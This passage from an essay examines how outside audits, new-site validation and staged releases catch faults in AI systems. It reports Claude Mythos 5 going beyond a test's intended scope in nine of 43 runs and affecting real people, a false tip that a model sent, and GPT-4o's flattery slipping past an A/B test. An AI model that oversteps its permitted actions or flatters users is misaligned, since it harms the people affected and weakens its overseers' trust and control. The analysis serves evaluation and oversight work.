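The record also leaves out faults that nobody has found. If Anthropic had not reviewed its transcripts, the false tip would probably still be an anonymous message in a spam folder. The two omissions bias the record in opposite directions, and no one knows which is larger. The published cases are good evidence that testing before release misses important faults, but they can't be used to estimate what proportion it misses.

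### What outside tests, new sites and staged releases have caught

Outsiders found the problems with the sepsis model and the face-analysis programs by testing something that the developers had not reported. Neither group needed a better model or inside knowledge of how the products worked. But both audits came after hospitals and other customers had started using the products, so they limited the damage but did not prevent it.

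Outside testers can find failures in AI agents with a small test if it creates the right conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one such case.

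The same test shows a risk of outside testing. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then but no longer does, and Claude's actions affected real people and organisations. The tests in the four earlier incidents also came from an outside partner. Outside testers have their own assumptions, and a developer who relies on their work without checking the set-up may end up sharing those assumptions.

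Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works. It has also built tools that, according to Bot Mutiny, blocked all the cases described in its October report. That is a sensible first check, but Anthropic had already found those cases. An outside team that invents new ones would test the tools better. Bot Mutiny also quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who argued that the disclosures underline the need for independent verification.

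Validation at a new site is most useful before anyone relies on the model. A hospital can run a sepsis model for a few months without showing its warnings to doctors, then compare the warnings with what happened to the patients. This could catch a poor match with local patients or warnings that come too late to help. The comparison needs a definition of sepsis that doesn't depend on the same assumption as the model, or the hospital will repeat the original mistake. A good result at one hospital is also weak evidence of how the model will do at the next, because accuracy varied so much across the nine that Lyons and colleagues studied.

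Staged release gives a model to a few users first, so that its early failures do less harm. OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models first to selected partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). If 1% of those 100 million conversations happen in the first stage, a fault that affects one in 10,000 will appear about 100 times, whereas 3,000 test conversations would probably contain none. Someone must still recognise the fault and report it. The early users must also resemble the later ones. If the early users are software companies, for example, they will probably not find faults in the model's advice on whether to stop taking a medicine.

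The A/B test of GPT-4o was a small staged release, and it failed to catch the model's flattery even though ordinary users took part. They presumably received flattering replies, but OpenAI measured whether they liked the model. OpenAI's quick rollback worked much better, although it could not undo advice that people had already followed. OpenAI also said that it would sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment directly before release. These volunteers are probably more enthusiastic about new models than most users, so OpenAI would learn more by asking them when the model agreed with something it should have questioned than by asking whether they liked it.
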